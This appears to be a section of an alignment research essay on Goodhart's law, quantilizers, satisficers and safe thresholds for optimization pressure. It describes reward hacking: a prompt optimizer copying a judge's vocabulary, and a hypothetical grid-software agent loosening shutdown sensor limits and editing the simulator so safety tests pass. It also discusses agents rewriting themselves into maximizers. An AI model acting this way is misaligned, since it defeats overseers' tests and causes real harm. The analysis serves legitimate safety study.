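Suppose the reference policy gives a worthless answer one time in ten, and the proxy scores that answer above all the others. If the agent draws ten answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it picks the worthless answer 65% of the time, at a KL divergence of at most 1.4. Under an error scale that starts near zero and grows with distance from the reference policy, this change would look fairly safe. The correlation formula does better because such a common flaw would also lower ρ, provided the designer has measured ρ honestly.

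Wahi describes a deployed system in which an optimizer revised the instructions to a language model. One revision copied the vocabulary that an automated judge preferred, which raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not improve the system's precision at identifying defects. The example also shows that the length of an edit is a poor measure of distance, because a few words in a prompt can change behaviour on every later input.

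### When errors have heavy tails

The size of the largest errors matters as much as their location. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an agent that keeps only options whose proxy reward exceeds some level, then raises that level without limit. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

If the true reward and the error are both normally distributed, and the true reward varies more, the true reward keeps rising with the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed this for errors that are independent of the true reward, and Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the two to be related. With a variance of 4 for the true reward and 1 for the error, 80% of each gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward when they are independent. The share falls to 71% if their covariance is 1, so that the proxy tends to be too high for good options,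 and rises to 100% if it is −1.

Even in this harmless case, the correlation between proxy and true reward shrinks towards zero among the selected options. In the independent example, it is 0.89 over all options but below 0.4 among those whose proxy reward is more than 4.5 standard deviations above average. A designer who measured ρ only on the agent's highest-scoring answers would wrongly conclude that the proxy had failed. The formula uses the correlation over the reference policy's behaviour.

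Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values, though rare, are far more common than under a bell curve. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the true reward is never negative and averages 1, while the error has a heavy tail and tends to be large when the true reward is small. In one version, options with a proxy reward above 20 have an average true reward of only 0.0025, because almost all of them score that high through a large error. If a heavy-tailed error is instead independent of the true reward, the proxy stops helping, but it doesn't drive the true reward to its minimum.

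Heavy tails also weaken the usual safeguard, a KL penalty. Majka and El-Mhamdi credit earlier work with showing that, when the proxy has a heavy tail, some policy always combines an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a small KL penalty and a low true reward. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer scoring above s with probability 1/s³, so that one answer in a trillion scores above 10,000. A new policy gives such an answer one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Those answers score 15,000 on average, so the policy's average proxy reward rises by about 15 points. Its KL divergence is only 0.02, but its chi-squared divergence is a million. The measure of distance matters more here than the choice between the rules, because a satisficer and a maxmin agent would both reject this policy under the correlation formula, which makes it safe only if ρ is above 0.999.

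A wider search makes the problem worse. When the search widens from 1,000 equally good options to a million, the winner's average overestimate rises only from 3.2 to 4.9 error scales if errors are normal. If the chance of an overestimate above s error scales is instead 1/s³, the average overestimate rises from about 14 to 135. No fixed horizon h would cover that growth, so a robustness that looked ample for a small search would give no assurance after a large one.

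### Capping the pressure directly

A designer could instead limit the pressure without estimating any errors. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such design, the quantilizer. It ranks the actions of a reference policy by proxy reward, takes the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by how often the reference policy takes it. With q = 1 it imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions the reference policy might take.

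A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most ten times the reference policy's if q = 0.1, and at most a hundred times if q = 0.01, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. Suppose one trade in a thousand crashes a market and does 1,000 points of damage, so the reference policy's average cost is 1 point. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an average cost of at most 10 points, while a maximizer might choose that trade every time. The cap also deals with the heavy-tailed example, since with q = 0.01 the probability of a one-in-a-trillion answer can rise to at most one in ten billion.

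This is closer to maxmin than it looks. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true reward into the proxy reward and a hidden part. The designer doesn't know the hidden part, but knows that its average under the reference policy is no worse than −k. If it is never positive, the quantilizer's true reward is at least

its average proxy reward − k/q.

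Carey shows that the maxmin strategy, which has the best guarantee over all such hidden rewards, is always a quantilizer with a suitable q.

To see what q might be, suppose the reference policy's proxy rewards follow a standard normal distribution and k = 0.1. The last column gives the result of the correlation formula for the same quantilizers, for which X = 1/q − 1.

| Fraction q | Average proxy reward | Largest hidden cost | Guaranteed reward | Lowest ρ for a gain of 0 |
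|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.3 | 0.96 |

The best guarantee comes from taking roughly the top fifth, or roughly the top 3% if k were 0.01. So a designer doesn't need an error model to cap how hard the agent optimizes, but choosing a good cap still requires some idea of how much the proxy leaves out.

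The guarantee also depends on the hidden reward having an upper limit. Without one, a huge hidden benefit among the actions the quantilizer discards could offset a huge hidden harm among those it keeps, and the average would still look acceptable. Carey proves that only pure imitation has a guarantee in that case.

Carey's experiments used human demonstrations of three simple games. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a plain maximizer learned to lean forward and fall over. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three games. But only one quantilizer, which imitated the top 1% of demonstrations in the hopping game, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee covered only a pinball game, not the hopping game, where they did best. One reason for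 these mixed results may be that a trained network only approximates a quantilizer.

MIRI adds that quantilizers depend heavily on the reference policy and behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent makes ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times more likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to whole sequences of actions, using a penalty in the reward function. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, so planning as a quantilizer is not fundamentally harder than planning as a maximizer.

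### Could a satisficer become a maximizer?

Satisficing might not limit optimization at all if the agent can rewrite its own code or build other agents. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that is satisfied once its expected reward reaches some level. The agent could reach that level by turning itself into a maximizer, since a maximizer earns at least as much expected reward as a satisficer would. If the other ways are complicated and rewriting its code is easy, the agent may well do that.

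A reader of the post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally needs an expected prize of 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected prize would be 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10, which would raise her expected prize to exactly 9, so she becomes a maximizer before the game starts.

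Other readers objected that Sally need not rewrite herself if she can commit to a whole strategy in advance, because she could plan to refuse the 9. That is true, but she would then behave as a maximizer would in this game. Another objection was that a satisficer already above its threshold gains nothing by rewriting itself. Armstrong replied that it also loses nothing, so whether it rewrites itself depends on how it breaks ties.

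Redefining the reward works better. If the agent gets no credit for anything above 9 paperclips, it has no reason to want more, although Armstrong notes that it might count its paperclips obsessively to be sure of having 9. If it gets credit only for a total between 8 and 11, becoming an unlimited maximizer would make it fail. Aspiration-based agents use this idea by aiming for a range. But one reader pointed out that a satisficer could build a separate maximizing helper, which might keep going after the satisficer had reached its goal.

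A robust satisficer has a different version of the problem, because it maximizes robustness. An agent that needs 3 points might keep gathering reserves indefinitely, because each extra reserve would let it tolerate a larger error. The designer can prevent this by making the agent satisfice on robustness too. With R_c = 3 and a required robustness of 1, for example, policies A, B and C all qualify, and the agent could take A because it is closest to the data.

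Whether a cautious agent would hand over to a maximizer depends on the error model. Suppose a fourth option is to build a helper that maximizes the proxy, with an estimated reward of 20. At R_c = 3, the robust satisficer prefers this option to B if the option's error scale is below 8.5. So does a maxmin agent with h = 2, while an entropic-risk maximizer with β = 2 needs an error scale below 7.5. A sensible designer would assign a much larger one, but only by foreseeing the option or using an error model that gives unfamiliar options a large error scale.

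A quantilizer has some built-in protection against handing its decisions to a maximizer. MIRI notes that maximizing isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, though it may be a good way to satisfice. If people hand their decisions to a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in ten thousand. This protection is only as good as the reference policy, and it weakens if people start routinely delegating to powerful AI systems.

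### Why a limited amount of optimization can help

Marklund and colleagues proved that fully optimizing a fixed proxy ends in catastrophe under certain conditions. Their main theorem says that a safe proxy must contain at least

D / (attainability)

bits of information about the true reward. Attainability is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a KL divergence that measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal is worth about 0.01, then D is 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, the designer would have to supply at least 2.3 million bits.

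That is a modest data set, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far larger. Their example is a coding agent that runs an energy grid's software, with a proxy that counts outages and passed safety tests. The agent loosens the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but couldn't forbid every trick in advance. Describing one safe future for the grid might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of these descriptions because most would be unattainable.

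The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome gives no information about any other. Reward models work only because the rewards of different outcomes are in fact related. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to outcomes that fall into known clusters, each with a single reward, and argue that clustering may not help much because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This argument is reasonable for an extreme case, but it doesn't establish how much information a reward model with realistic generalization would need.

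Pessimism alone does not exempt an agent from the theorem. If a designer lowers each outcome's reward to account for uncertainty before the agent learns about its environment, the result is another fixed reward function, and the theorem covers all fixed reward functions. The deductions help only if they include enough of the missing information. By contrast, a penalty for leaving the reference policy limits the agent's behaviour directly.

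Marklund and colleagues use such a penalty in their result about limited optimization, which they call Goldilocks' law. The agent maximizes

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from a set of uninformed policies,

where a larger λ means more optimization pressure. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than the uninformed policies, as long as those policies are not all equally good. The law doesn't say that the designer's own proxy is the right one, or how to find λ.

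Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. They regard the severe form of Goodhart's law as the plausible default. The results for light-tailed errors, where the true reward can keep rising indefinitely, suggest that this is too strong as a general claim. But a developer rarely knows which kind of error a proxy has. A chatbot's developer can sample human judgements during training and stop when they start to decline, whereas an agent in charge of an energy grid might do irreversible harm before anyone noticed a decline.

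### A threshold with a meaning

If R_c sets the optimization pressure, it needs a better basis than a percentage of the best estimate. One candidate is the baseline value from *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that does worse than this has done harm on balance.

To measure how much harm the agent does, they add an orthogonal value, which is the true reward of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, the baseline might be the value of a city that players have built and keep improving, and the orthogonal value might be the value of a world of randomly placed blocks. The degree of catastrophe is how far the agent lowers the true reward below the baseline, as a share of the gap between the baseline and the orthogonal value. A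 robot that knocks over a vase lowers the true reward by only a tiny fraction of that gap.

The reference policy's performance is a different threshold, and Marklund and colleagues object to treating any result below it as the same kind of failure, because the reference policy may already be very good. Suppose it beats having no agent by one standard deviation of true reward. A policy that must stay above that baseline may then fall up to one standard deviation below the reference policy. P would meet this requirement at any correlation of zero or more, and Q at any correlation above 0.53.

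But the reference policy would also meet it, whatever the correlation, so a robust satisficer with the baseline as its only threshold would not optimize at all. The baseline is therefore more useful as a floor. A designer could require every candidate policy to stay above it under a generous allowance for error, and use another rule to choose among those that pass.

The designer also has to predict what would happen without the agent, and the present state is a poor substitute for that prediction. Marklund and colleagues calculate this baseline for a small grid world in which a person gradually moves towards a goal. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from progress the person would have made alone. An agent that earned 5 would appear to improve on the starting position, but it would leave the value more than a third below the baseline.
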